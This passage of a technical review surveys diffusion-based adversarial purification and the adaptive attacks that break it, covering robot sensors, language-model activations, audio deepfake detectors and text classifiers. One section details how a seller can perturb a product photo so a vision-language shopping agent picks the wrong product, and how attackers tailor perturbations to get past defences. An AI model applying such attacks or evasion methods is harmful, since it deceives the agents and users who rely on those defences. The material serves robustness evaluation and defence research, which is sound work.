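Neither paper found an improvement over the pre-trained baseline on three simpler tasks with fewer controls. On the cart-and-pole task, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues explain that the learned model was already accurate and the search stayed near past experience, so there was little to correct.

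A planner could also exploit errors in the penalty. Boney, Di Palo and colleagues argue that a denoiser avoids this because it learns the gradient of the log density, called the score, directly. Boney, Kannala and Ilin argue nearly the opposite, that learning the score directly is less robust than deriving it from an explicit energy. Yoon and colleagues preferred to learn the score directly for image purification. The two approaches differ less than this suggests, because the energy network also learns through its gradient. Success with gradient search on one running robot does not show whether an optimiser could defeat either penalty.

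### Correcting an agent's observations

An agent can also fail because its sensors measure the current state incorrectly. *DMBP* (Yang and Xu, 2024) studies this problem in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and can't practise with faulty sensors. Its purifier, the Diffusion Model-Based Predictor (DMBP), corrects each observation before an existing policy chooses an action.

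DMBP uses more information than an image purifier because its diffusion model receives the agent's last action and the previous corrected states as well as the disturbed observation. If a robot's arm was lowered at the last step and its motors have just moved it slightly, only a few current positions are plausible. This history can help distinguish an unusual state from a bad reading.

But when corrected states are used as history, a mistake in one correction affects the next, as in a simulator. In ordinary training, the network would see only true past states, so it wouldn't learn to handle its own mistakes. Yang and Xu instead train it over several consecutive steps and feed its earlier estimates into later ones. The training loss is the sum of the noise-prediction errors at these steps.

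DMBP runs 50 random denoising processes for each observation and averages the results. Averaging reduces random variation, but when two very different states fit the evidence, their average can be implausible, like the value near zero in the earlier two-point example.

It can also fill in readings from sensors that have stopped working. At each denoising step, it adds the matching amount of noise to the known readings and combines them with generated values for the missing ones. Repeating this several times at the same noise level helps make the known and generated values consistent.

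Yang and Xu report that DMBP substantially improved existing policies on standard tasks with random sensor noise, and that it also worked when several readings were missing. Its main practical weakness is the choice of noise level. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) notes that users must set the number of diffusion steps by hand for each scale and type of noise. In that paper's comparison, the best setting differed between environments, and the reported DMBP results used the best setting found at test time, an advantage a deployed robot would not have.

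*ADG* (2025) points out that diffusion models also typically need clean training data, which recorded sensor readings may not provide. A purifier trained on readings with a constant error could learn to reproduce that error.

*Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) found that diffusion reduced the distance between true states and states disturbed by an attack when the purifier processed both. However, a purifier that turned every observation into the same state would reduce this distance to zero, and the agent would learn nothing from its sensors. The measure would have the same limitation for ordinary noise. The distance from the purified observation to the original true state would be more informative.

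### Returning edited activations to their usual range

Projection can also happen inside a model. A language model represents each piece of text, or token, as a list of numbers called activations, which change from layer to layer. Researchers can steer the model by adding to these activations a direction associated with a concept, such as positive sentiment. A large addition can produce activations that the later layers rarely receive, making the text repetitive or incoherent.

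Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained a diffusion model called the Generative Latent Prior (GLP) on one billion activations from ordinary web text. They used the middle layer of language models with one billion and eight billion parameters. After steering, they rescale the edited activation z and mix it equally with Gaussian noise ε:

z_t = (1 − t) z + t ε, with t = 0.5.

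GLP then denoises the mixture in 20 steps, and the language model continues from the result.

GLP adds much more noise than DiffPure. If the activations were Gaussian, this process would keep about 71% of a shift in a direction where their standard deviation is 1, but only 10% where it is 0.1. It would remove most of an unusual change, but also part of the intended one. A fair test would therefore compare the fluency of text produced with and without GLP at the same strength of the concept.

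Luo and colleagues varied the steering strength and used a language model to grade the output for both concept and fluency. GLP improved the trade-off between the two on 500 randomly selected concept directions. In one example, steering toward scientific testing methods without GLP produced a phrase repeated in a loop, while steering with GLP produced an ordinary sentence about testing methods. GLP also improved the trade-off for three personality traits, including "evil", so bringing activations back to their usual range can make text more fluent without making its content safer.

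Better generative models helped. For the smaller language model, GLP's training loss followed

L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1 · C^(−0.169),

where C is the amount of training computation. Sixty times more computation halves the gap to the minimum of 0.52, and steering improved along with the loss. The benefit was greatest when the added direction was at least as long as a typical activation.

GLP lost some information even when the activations were unedited. Passing them through it raised the larger language model's prediction loss by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for a sparse autoencoder, a common tool for decomposing activations. The increase was 0.086 for a version of the language model trained to follow instructions, whose activations GLP had not been trained on. GLP also treats each token separately, so it can't use the surrounding activations to determine whether an unusual one is correct.

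### When an unusual input is real

All these methods estimate what an input should have been from what is common, so they can replace a rare but correct input with a common one, as in the earlier example of a rare class.

Suppose a sensor reading matches a rare state exactly, and a common state lies at a distance d from it. By Xiao and colleagues' condition, a purifier that assumes Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ and returns the more probable state keeps the rare one only if

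d > σ √(2 log(p_c/p_r)),

where p_c and p_r are the probabilities of the common and the rare state.

If the rare state is 100 times less common, it must be more than 3.0σ away from the common one. If it is 10,000 times less common, the distance rises to 4.3σ. Doubling the assumed noise level doubles the required distance, which raises it more than making the state another 100 times rarer does. This is part of the trade-off in choosing t*.

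In this example, the purifier made a perfect reading wrong. Its output could still be the best one on average, so average accuracy can hide the problem. If rare inputs make up 1% of the total, getting all of them wrong lowers overall accuracy by at most one percentage point. A two-point gain on the remaining inputs would more than offset that.

Gao and colleagues warn that a diffusion model trained on biased data may remove important or sensitive attributes from people or objects. They also show an example in which their diffusion model added spurious details to an undamaged photograph of a peacock. In planning, a penalty on unfamiliar actions also discourages exploration. Boney, Kannala and Ilin found that their method learned well on Half-cheetah from less than 17 minutes of experience, but that other methods eventually overtook it. They suggest that a lack of exploration explains this.

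Several designs partly protect unusual inputs. DDA keeps the prediction on the original image, but a confident prediction on a wrongly repaired image can outweigh it. Thermalizer leaves a state alone when its estimated noise is low, but a rare real state may look noisy. DMBP's use of history helps when an unusual state develops gradually, but may not when one arises suddenly. For example, if someone pushes a robot's arm, the new position is real even though the robot's last action didn't cause it, and the purifier may output the position the arm would have reached without the push.

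## Tests in which the attacker did not plan for the purifier

An attacker who doesn't know about the purifier f looks for a change δ to the input x that makes the model g fail on x + δ. The system computes g(f(x + δ)), but the attacker has no reason to prefer changes that still make g fail after purification. In Hill and colleagues' step-count experiment, for example, purification raised accuracy on such attacks from zero to 79%.

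The purifier also only has to disrupt one fixed change, not every change within the budget. So accuracy in such a test is an upper limit on accuracy against an attacker who searches the same budget with f in mind.

### Who moves last

How realistic these tests are depends on whether the attacker or the defender acts last. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) studied tools that people use to alter their photographs before posting them online, so that face recognition models trained on the photographs will fail. Once a company has collected a photograph, the person who posted it can't change the perturbation, but the company can keep trying new models. Fawkes, a tool released in July 2020, gave no protection against a model published in March 2021.

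Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that when someone attacks a deployed classifier, the defender has to commit to a defence first, and the attacker can then adapt to it.

A defender can expect an unprepared attacker in two situations. In the first, the attacker fixed the perturbation before the defender chose the purifier, as with stored recordings or images published years ago. In the second, the purifier is already running but the attacker doesn't know about it. The defender's advantage is less secure in the second situation, because it ends once the attacker learns of the purifier, and an attacker who can submit inputs and watch the results may discover it.

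### An agent choosing products

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of the second situation. The agent in this test uses Qwen3-VL-8B, an openly available model that processes images and text. It receives a 960 × 540 pixel picture of a shop page with a search box and five products, and has to choose the product named in the box. The attacker is a seller who wants the agent to choose a different one. The seller knows the model but not the defence, and may change only the photograph of their own product.

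The perturbations may change each colour value by up to 64/255, eight times the usual limit. Such changes are visible, but two people labelled the altered photographs at least as accurately as the originals, so the right choice remained clear. Lin and colleagues used the undefended model to compute eight perturbations for each page, then scored each defence on whichever perturbation worked best against it. On 43 of 60 pages, at least one of the eight made the undefended agent choose the seller's product.

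The purifier was Divide-and-Conquer (DC), an existing diffusion method that adds more noise to the parts of an image the model attends to most. Lin and colleagues cut its denoising from 200 steps to four and ran it on overlapping tiles so it could process the page at full size. They compared it with three simple transformations, which were JPEG compression, fewer colour levels and added Gaussian noise. To make the comparison fair, they chose settings for these that lowered accuracy on unattacked pages by no more than the purifier did. They call this loss of accuracy the clean cost.

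The table includes two variants of the purifier and the results of a later test in which the attacker knew the defence. Brackets give 95% intervals.

| Defence | Clean cost, in points (200 pages) | Attacker unaware (60 pages) | Attacker unaware (273 new pages) | Attacker aware (60 pages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC, four steps | 3.0 | 87.5% [79.2, 94.2] | 83.2% [78.8, 87.4] | 57.5% [45.0, 70.0] |
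| DC, four steps, more noise | 5.3 | 89.2% [81.7, 95.8] | 88.3% [84.8, 91.8] | 80.8% [70.8, 90.0] |
| Diffusion, one noise level | 4.0 | 85.0% [75.0, 93.3] | 79.5% [74.4, 84.2] | 50.8% [38.3, 63.3] |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% [28.3, 51.7] | 44.0% [38.1, 49.8] | 8.3% [1.7, 16.7] |

When the attacker did not plan for the purifier, the four-step version kept accuracy at 87.5%, close to its 90.0% on unattacked pages. Among simple transformations with the same loss of accuracy on unattacked pages, JPEG compression did best, at 40.0%. The gap is too large to be due to chance, and a similar one appeared on new pages and with a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The original 200-step purifier was about as accurate as the four-step version, at 88.3%, but took 46 seconds per run instead of one.

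The size of the gap depends partly on the rule about accuracy lost on unattacked pages. Stronger JPEG compression, at quality 10, kept 68.3% accuracy under attack but lowered accuracy on unattacked pages by 7.5 points. That was the highest accuracy under attack among 21 settings of the simple transformations, but still well below the purifier's.

The attacks also favoured the purifier over the simple defences. Lin and colleagues optimised three of the eight perturbations to survive JPEG compression, rescaling, noise and blur, as a seller might if the shop's website processes uploaded photographs. Most of these steps resemble the simple defences, but none resembles a diffusion model. JPEG and blur kept accuracy between 95.0% and 96.7% against an earlier attack that lacked this preparation and had a budget of 8/255. They kept only 28.3% to 31.7% against the prepared attacks, which also had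 the larger budget.

An attacker can therefore weaken a defence without knowing exactly what it is. In a separate test with changes of up to 8/255, Lin and colleagues used JPEG at quality 20 as the defence. Accuracy was 66.9% when the attacker had prepared for qualities between 60 and 95. Adding a perturbation prepared for qualities down to 10 lowered accuracy to 57.1%. Similarly, a seller who suspected some diffusion purifier was in use could prepare for several likely ones.

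### The cost of resizing

Most diffusion purifiers work at the fixed resolution of their diffusion model, often 256 × 256 pixels. The shop page has about eight times as many pixels, so shrinking it discards much of the detail.

Lin and colleagues measured the effect on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. On 250 unattacked questions, purification after resizing lowered the score by 35.7 points [29.5, 42.0], compared with 4.0 points [0.5, 7.6] at the original resolution. On 1,000 new questions, the losses were 41.5 and 5.9 points. Resizing did less harm on shop pages because the agent could still recognise many products in small photographs, but the loss on unattacked pages rose from 3.0 to 16.5 points.

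The small drop at full resolution also depended on a majority vote over 20 random purifications of each photograph, which would take about 28 seconds at the reported speed. When Lin and colleagues instead averaged the scores of four runs, the drop grew from 4.0 to 10.8 points. The drop was also larger with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Resizing caused a drop of 58.8 points, 32.3 more than purification at full resolution, which must therefore have caused a drop of about 26 points.

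### Estimating where and how strong the attack is

DC adds more noise to the 15% of the page that gets the most attention from the model, because adding the same noise everywhere seems wasteful if the attack affects only one photograph. When Lin and colleagues removed this feature, accuracy under attack fell 3.3 points [−1.7, 9.2], from 87.5% to 84.2%. On the new pages, the difference was 1.6 points [−0.7, 4.0]. Neither result is clearly different from zero.

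SSNI, the purifier by Sun and colleagues, also adjusts the noise to the strength of the attack, by estimating a noise level for each input. It kept 56.7% accuracy, while a fixed noise level that lost the same accuracy on clean inputs kept 75.0%, an advantage of 18.3 points [8.3, 30.0] for the fixed level. On new pages, the fixed level's advantage was 17.9 points [12.8, 23.4].

SSNI chose too little noise because its estimate hardly responded to some of the attacks. Five of the eight perturbations were broad, smooth changes in colour, which can look like normal shading, and they raised the estimated noise level by only about 1%. Sun and colleagues had found that the length of the score rises with attack strength, but they measured ordinary attacks of up to 8/255. Against the smaller attacks on TextVQA, SSNI did almost as well as DC (84.7% versus 87.6%).

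SSNI's estimates had some value even on the shop pages. A purifier that used SSNI's average noise level there, 0.048, on every page kept only 33.3% accuracy. But a higher fixed level gave better protection than SSNI for the same loss of accuracy on unattacked pages.

Knowing exactly where to purify would not have reduced the performance loss on clean pages either. When Lin and colleagues purified only the product photographs in another test, the loss was 1.05 times that from purifying the whole page. The agent bases its choice on the photographs, so purifying the part an attacker wants to change can also damage the information the agent uses.

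Purification with DC defeated most of the attacks that used smooth perturbations, even though a median of 91% of the perturbation's energy remained in the photograph afterwards. This fits Liu and Wei's finding that purified images can be classified correctly without returning to the original.

### When the seller learns about the defence

Lin and colleagues also tested a seller who knows the defence and can optimise the photograph for the exact page where the agent will see it. For the diffusion purifiers, they computed gradients through every denoising step and averaged them over two random runs (expectation over transformation, or EOT). JPEG rounds numbers, which leaves no useful gradient, so they used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which replaces such a step with a simple approximation when computing gradients.

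When the attacker knew which defence was in use, the diffusion purifier's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 57.5%, and JPEG's fell from 40.0% to 8.3%. Both lost about 30 points, so the purifier kept its large lead. The original gap is therefore unlikely to have come only from preparing the attacks for JPEG.

The 57.5% is an upper limit because the attack ran for only 60 steps. On 20 pages, Lin and colleagues continued the attack to 180 steps and added a restart. Accuracy fell from 95.0% to 80.0% for the purifier with one noise level, and from 97.5% to 95.0% for DC. DC's small drop is weak evidence that the attack on it had stopped improving, because its accuracy on these pages was already far above its average in the main test.

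The version of DC with more noise kept 80.8% but lost a further 2.3 points on clean inputs. More noise may protect better, or it may only make successful attacks harder to find. Stronger adaptive attacks on standard image classifiers have greatly reduced several purifiers' apparent robustness.

### Purifying suspicious recordings

In *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kayhan and Yan (2026) studied detectors that distinguish genuine from computer-generated speech. The attacker alters a fake recording slightly so that the detector accepts it as genuine. Purification is risky here because the detector relies on subtle traces of speech synthesis, and a purifier that removes those traces along with the attack would help the fake pass as genuine.

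Their solution is to purify strongly only when a recording looks suspicious. They first purify it lightly and measure the change in the detector's score:

d(v) = s(v) − s(P(v)).

Here v is the recording, P(v) its lightly purified version and s the detector's score for genuine speech. An attack that fooled the detector is likely to be fragile, so light purification should lower the score sharply, whereas the score of an unattacked recording should change little. If the change in score, d(v), exceeds a threshold set on unattacked recordings, the system strongly purifies the original recording before making a decision. Otherwise it leaves the recording unchanged.

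The diffusion model processes spectrograms, which are pictures of how a sound's frequencies change over time. Kayhan and Yan trained it on both genuine and fake speech so it would learn to preserve the traces of synthesis.

They tested three detectors on 600 fake and 600 genuine recordings, using three attacks designed without the defence in mind. They report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes accepted equals the share of genuine recordings rejected. The table shows this rate averaged over the three attacks.

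| Detector | No defence | Quantisation | Diffusion on every recording | Gated diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 52.6% | 5.5% | 8.4% | 3.8% |
| RawGAT-ST | 22.7% | 14.6% | 8.1% | 3.5% |
| Res-TSSDNet | 48.7% | 28.1% | 25.2% | 18.8% |

Gated purification had the lowest average error with all three detectors, and beat all nine alternatives when Kayhan and Yan also counted errors on unattacked recordings. It raised the error rate on unattacked recordings by less than one percentage point. Quantisation, which rounds the sound values, did better than ordinary diffusion on AASIST, so a generative model isn't always worth the extra computation. The gated system took 8 to 15 seconds to process an average unattacked recording.

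In development tests with AASIST under one attack, the error rate was 9.3% when the gate let the system purify only flagged recordings, compared with 24.4% when the system strongly purified every recording. However, Kayhan and Yan chose the settings using examples of the same three kinds of attack, so a new kind might succeed more often.

The gate's success is compatible with the results for the shopping agent, where estimates based on the input didn't help. SSNI estimates how unusual an image looks, while the gate measures how the detector responds to a small disturbance, and a smooth perturbation can look ordinary but still be fragile.

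An attacker who knows about the gate can avoid this fragility by making the score stable under light purification. Kayhan and Yan tested this with BPDA and EOT on 120 fake and 120 genuine recordings. The gate had flagged more than 90% of the earlier attacks on AASIST and RawGAT-ST, but flagged only about a third of the new ones. On AASIST, the error rate rose to 25.0%, compared with 16.7% for quantisation. On RawGAT-ST, it was 13.3%, compared with 14.2% for ordinary diffusion, a difference of only one recording in 120.

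The attack used only 20 steps and, when computing gradients, treated the whole defence as if it left the recording unchanged. Kayhan and Yan acknowledge that more steps or more random samples might increase the damage.

### Text

Text is harder to purify than images because a purifier can add a little noise to a colour value but can't change a word by a small amount. *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Song and Qiu, 2022) instead hides random words and inserts blanks between words. A language model fills in the gaps, and a classifier averages its predictions over 10 such copies.

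One test of the method used film reviews and TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with similar ones. When the attack could choose from 50 substitutes for each word, accuracy rose from 2.8% without the defence to 51.0% with it. With 12 substitutes, it rose from 20.4% to 81.5%. On news articles, which are much shorter, the gain with 50 substitutes was smaller, from 19.4% to 34.9%.

These figures include the effect of adversarial training. In a smaller test on 100 reviews, purification without adversarial training gave 72% accuracy, compared with 10% for the undefended classifier. Accuracy was only 20% with one copy instead of 10, so most of the gain came from averaging.

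TextFooler gets some information about the defence because it tries substitutions on the defended system and measures how the confidence score changes. Random purification makes these scores noisy, which can mislead the search. Li and colleagues suggest that averaging more copies could help the attacker by making small differences in the score detectable. Some of the protection may therefore come from misleading the search rather than repairing the text. In one of their examples, the classifier was right even though many of the substituted words remained after purification.

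*MaskPure* (Gietz and Kalita, 2024) extended random masking to defend against attacks that change individual letters, without adversarial training. Words are discrete, so Gaussian noise cannot be added to them directly. *DiffuseDef* (2024) instead adds the noise to a language model's internal representation of the text and removes it with a diffusion model. The evidence is still limited, and *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* lists only three diffusion-based defences for text classifiers.

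Randomness also complicates tests on chatbots. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested defences with an attack that took the whole system into account. It almost completely broke most of the deterministic defences, but those that randomly hide or replace parts of the input kept more than 60% robustness. Chen and colleagues consider those figures far too high, because randomness can prevent the search from finding attacks that would succeed.

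### Protective perturbations on art

Artists have used adversarial perturbations to defend themselves. Tools such as Glaze and Mist make small changes to a picture before the artist publishes it, so that an image generator trained on it will fail to copy the artist's style. The artist is technically the attacker here, and has to act before the person copying the style, who can then use a purifier.

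Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested three protection tools on work by five historical and five contemporary artists. They put protected pictures through ordinary image processing, including purification, and then trained image generators on them. They asked people to compare the output with images from generators trained on unprotected pictures. If the protection had no effect, people should prefer the images based on protected art half the time. With the most effective processing, people preferred those images at a median rate above 40% for each tool.

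The protection varied considerably between artists, and the raters were online workers, who may judge differently from artists. But the tools had clearly lost most of their effect, and the processing used techniques that already existed when the tools came out. The makers of Glaze responded with a version designed to resist the methods in the study. Hönig and colleagues point out that the new version can't protect pictures people have already downloaded.

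Later work suggests the problem is general. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found that general-purpose image models could remove protections added by six schemes, including some for faces and some that mark an image's origin. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) explains that the owner has to optimise the protection for a particular model, while anyone who obtains the image can use a different one.

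Planning for purification has had mixed results. Pleimling and colleagues tried to build two protections that would survive their image model, and both failed. *De-AntiFake* (2025) reports similar difficulties with recordings altered to prevent voice cloning, even when the protection took the purifier into account. Yang, Cao and colleagues had more success in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025).

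Yang and colleagues found that random purifications of one image differ from each other far more than the protected image differs from the original. This variation makes it hard to steer the purifier toward an output that keeps the protection. They therefore designed perturbations that make the purifier distort fine details, and some of this distortion also appeared in images from a generator trained on the purified images.

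A protective perturbation has to disrupt everything a generator later learns from the picture, which is harder than making a known classifier give one wrong answer. Yang and colleagues optimised their perturbations against representative purifiers, but an artist would need them to work against purifiers that don't exist yet.

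## Tests in which the attacker optimises through the purifier

An attacker who knows about the purifier f attacks the whole system g(f(x)). The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts near the original image and repeats

x ← Π[x + α · sign(∇ₓ L(g(f(x)), y))].

Here L is the loss for the correct label y, α is a small step such as 2/255, and Π moves the image back inside the permitted budget. The gradient gives the direction in which to change each colour value, but it is hard to compute through a purifier. If the attacker computes it incorrectly, the attack fails and the purifier looks robust. Reported robustness has fallen several times as researchers computed the gradient more accurately. Reported robustness also depends on how researchers score a defence that gives random answers.

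### Approximating the gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven gave attackers poor gradients. Some of these contained steps without a useful derivative, while others were randomised or ran so many network evaluations in a row that the gradient vanished or exploded. Better attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

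PixelDefend was one of the seven. Its output stays the same under most tiny changes to the input and occasionally jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Song and colleagues had reported 46% accuracy at 8/255 and dismissed an attack through the whole purifier as impractical. Athalye and colleagues attacked it with BPDA, which uses the approximation

∇ₓ g(f(x)) ≈ ∇g(z), evaluated at z = f(x).

The attacker purifies the image, works out which change to the purified image would most increase the classifier's error, and makes that change to the unpurified image. This treats the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged, which is reasonable when its input and output are close. The attack reduced accuracy with PixelDefend to 9%. The attacker still has to run the real purifier to get the purified image. When Athalye and colleagues approximated that step too, the attack on PixelDefend failed completely.

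For random defences they used EOT, which follows the gradient of the average result:

∇ₓ E[L(g(f(x)), y)] = E[∇ₓ L(g(f(x)), y)].

The attacker estimates the right-hand side by averaging the gradients from several random runs, because the gradient from a single run can point in a direction that helps only against that run's noise.

Defense-GAN did better, with 55% accuracy on handwritten digits, partly because its projection was imprecise. Athalye and colleagues found misclassified digits that were close to the originals and that the generator could produce. A perfect projection would have left those digits unchanged, and so still misclassified, but Defense-GAN's search was imprecise enough to move many of them.

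They also list signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reasons. With a large enough perturbation budget, every attack should succeed, because the attacker could replace the entire image. An attack that doesn't use gradients shouldn't beat one that does. And a defence that only makes each attack ten times slower to compute doesn't make the model more robust.

### The first results for newer purifiers

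Hill and colleagues tested their Langevin purifier with BPDA and EOT together. They averaged 15 purifications for each gradient, ran 50 attack steps from each of five starting points, and used the whole CIFAR-10 test set. At 8/255, accuracy was 54.9%, compared with 45.8% for a standard adversarially trained network.

To get a more exact gradient for DiffPure, Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method. Ordinary software computes gradients by storing every intermediate result, but 100 calls to a diffusion network produce more than a graphics card can hold. The adjoint method needs little memory because it solves a second differential equation from the purified image back to the noisy one, reconstructing the intermediate images along the way.

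They combined this gradient with AutoAttack's four attacks and averaged 20 random runs. On 512 CIFAR-10 images, DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy at 8/255. Among the adversarially trained networks they compared that had the same architecture and used no extra data, the best kept 65.24%. BPDA was much weaker, leaving DiffPure with 81.40% accuracy. This may be because DiffPure changes images considerably, as Liu and Wei found, so its output is a poor stand-in for its input.

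### Shorter purifiers for computing gradients

The adjoint method is exact in theory, but small numerical errors can spoil the reconstructed images. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced it with a surrogate process. The surrogate removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, longer steps, for example 10 instead of 100, so ordinary software can compute its gradient directly. The attacker uses the surrogate only to design the attack, then tests it on the full purifier.

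The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The earlier attack on DiffPure used adjoint gradients, and the others used BPDA.

| Defence | Earlier attack | Direct gradients |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 74.4% | 46.8% |
| GDMP | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| ADP | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| DISCO | 47.2% | 0.0% |

DISCO is a purifier that does not use diffusion. The defences had not changed, so the older attacks had missed many successful perturbations. Lee and Kim also tested SODEF, another defence that operates at test time. SODEF seemed to raise its classifier's accuracy from 53.7% to 57.8% under adjoint gradients, but accuracy was 49.3% under direct gradients, so the defence had made the classifier less accurate.

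AutoAttack was a poor choice for attacking random purifiers. With the improved gradients, it left DiffPure at 63.6%, while plain PGD with EOT reduced it to 46.8%. AutoAttack adjusts its search according to the loss, so random variation in the loss could misdirect the search. It can also return an image that the classifier got wrong only by chance.

Lee and Kim's advice largely follows the guidelines Croce and colleagues (2022) proposed for evaluating test-time defences in general. Croce and colleagues suggested including attacks that ignore the defence or need no gradients. Such attacks are usually weaker, but they can reveal a problem if a gradient-based attack does worse than they do.

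DiffPure's reported robustness barely changed for a smaller attack budget. At an l2 size of 0.5, Nie and colleagues had reported 78.6%, and Lee and Kim measured 79.5%. An 8/255 attack can have a much larger l2 size, so the collapse at 8/255 doesn't mean that DiffPure fails against every small perturbation.

### Exact gradients and software errors

Checkpointing lets the attacker compute exact gradients with limited memory. The attacker stores the image after each denoising step but discards the network's internal results. The attacker then works backward from the last step, recomputes those results one step at a time, and combines the steps with the chain rule. This roughly doubles the computing time, but the memory for the internal results no longer grows with the number of steps.

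Kang, Song and Li used a form of this idea in DiffAttack, which also rewards the attacker for disturbing the intermediate images. Wang and colleagues' DiffHammer is instead meant to concentrate on the random paths that an attack can exploit, because gradients from the other paths might push the attack in the wrong direction. Both methods were designed specifically for diffusion purifiers.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, in *DiffBreak*, a paper from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, argue that much of the difficulty came from faulty gradients. They identified several errors in earlier attacks:

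- **Mismatched times.** A common solver rounds the times of its steps differently from ordinary code. When the attacker recomputes a step, the network may therefore receive a slightly different time. In a test on one image, the resulting error was as large as the gradient itself at DiffPure's usual noise level.
- **Mismatched step sizes.** DiffHammer's software ran the purifier with short steps but computed gradients for long ones.
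- **Missing paths.** Earlier attacks on GDMP followed the input's effect through the noisy image but ignored its effect through the guidance.
- **Too few random runs.** Earlier attacks averaged 10 to 20 runs, but the gradient kept becoming more stable up to about 64.

The error from mismatched times is hard to interpret. Kassis and colleagues take an error of 100% to mean that the faulty gradient was almost at right angles to the correct one, but a faulty gradient close to zero would give the same figure. A measurement on one image also can't show how much the error affected accuracy.

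When each final attacked image was scored after one purification, exact gradients lowered DiffPure's accuracy to 48.05%, about the same level Lee and Kim had already reached with an approximate surrogate. An earlier exact-gradient test by Yiming Liu and colleagues had left it at 62.11%. For GDMP, exact gradients lowered accuracy from 24.53% to 19.53%, probably because they included the guidance paths that had been missing.

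Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, applied checkpointing to Hill and colleagues' Langevin purifier, which takes 1,500 steps. That purifier has an unusual problem. The derivative of one Langevin step is

∂X(k+1)/∂X(k) = I − (τ²/2) ∇²U(X(k)),

where I is the identity and ∇²U contains the second derivatives of the energy. The original network used an activation function made of two straight lines. Its second derivatives are therefore zero almost everywhere, and every step has the identity as its derivative. The exact gradient is then the same as BPDA's and tells the attacker nothing about the way the energy landscape bends over longer distances.

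Du and colleagues retrained the energy model with a smooth version of the activation function. The retrained model's accuracy was 49.8% under BPDA, close to the 53.5% they measured for the original, but fell to 6.1% when the attack used exact gradients. This result strictly applies only to the retrained model, but the two purifiers have the same structure and behave similarly under BPDA. Much of the original's reported 54.9% accuracy was therefore probably due to attacking it with a gradient that didn't expose its weaknesses.

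The same study found that a diffusion purifier needs suitable training data. A purifier trained on a mix of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images kept 37.9% accuracy under attack, compared with 35.5% for one trained on CIFAR-10 alone. A purifier trained on pictures of food kept only 7.7%, although its accuracy on unattacked images was 82.8%.

### Scoring a defence that gives random answers

Even with a perfect gradient, researchers have to decide what counts as a successful attack when the label varies from run to run. Suppose each run on an attacked image is right with probability q, independently of the others. One test succeeds with probability q, while the chance that all N runs are right is

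q^N.

Worst-of-N accuracy counts an image as correct only if all N purification runs lead to the correct label. Under a majority vote, the defender purifies the image N times and returns the most common label. The table shows how much the two accuracies differ for N = 10. For simplicity, a vote succeeds in the table only if at least six runs are correct.

| One run right | All ten right | At least six right |
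|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 100.0% |
| 90% | 34.9% | 99.8% |
| 70% | 2.8% | 85.0% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 37.7% |

If the system gets an image right on 90% of runs, the image usually fails the worst-of-ten test because at least one of the ten runs is wrong, but a majority vote over those runs is almost always right. Voting amplifies whichever answer is more common, so it makes a weak defence worse. If only 30% of runs are right, the chance that at least six of ten are right is less than 5%.

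Athalye and colleagues sometimes counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten runs. Even by this standard, their attack on a defence that randomly resized images reduced accuracy to zero. This result is hard to dispute, because chance errors alone would rarely produce it.

Hill and colleagues object to treating chance errors as successes, so they count an attack as successful only if their average of 150 runs gives the wrong label. Du and colleagues follow the same principle with 50 runs. They warn that stopping at the first wrong answer can exaggerate an attack's success, because the loss is often much lower at that point than later in the search.

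They also rescored older attacks in this way. On 100 images, DiffPure's accuracy was 91.7% under an attack with adjoint gradients, compared with 93.3% without an attack. The original adjoint results may therefore have included many chance errors as well as successful attacks. With DiffAttack's perturbations, accuracy was 61.6%, compared with the 46.9% that Kang and colleagues had reported.

Purifying each image once gives an unbiased estimate of the average accuracy of a single run over many images, provided the attacker has fixed the images beforehand. Kassis and colleagues go too far in calling such a test statistically invalid, though one run is weak evidence about any particular image. The estimate is also noisier than one based on repeated purifications. In three trials on the same 60 images, Du and colleagues found a standard deviation of 5.4 points with one purification and 1.7 points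 with 50.

### What survives accurate attacks

Kassis and colleagues tested DiffPure and GDMP on 256 CIFAR-10 images with a large WideResNet-70-16 classifier. Their attacks ran for up to 100 steps at 8/255, with ten random runs for both the gradient and the scoring. The BPDA results show the effect of the gradient separately from that of the scoring.

| Attack gradient | DiffPure, worst of ten | DiffPure, vote | GDMP, worst of ten | GDMP, vote |
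|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 32.8% | 72.3% | 27.7% | 53.5% |
| Exact | 17.2% | 39.5% | 7.0% | 16.8% |

Both choices greatly affect the measured accuracy. For DiffPure, better gradients lower the vote's accuracy by 33 points. With exact gradients, switching from the vote to worst-of-ten lowers accuracy by another 22. Kassis and colleagues give no error bars, but with 256 images the 95% margin of error is about 6 points for DiffPure's vote, about 3 for GDMP's worst-of-ten figure, and about 5 for the other exact-gradient results.

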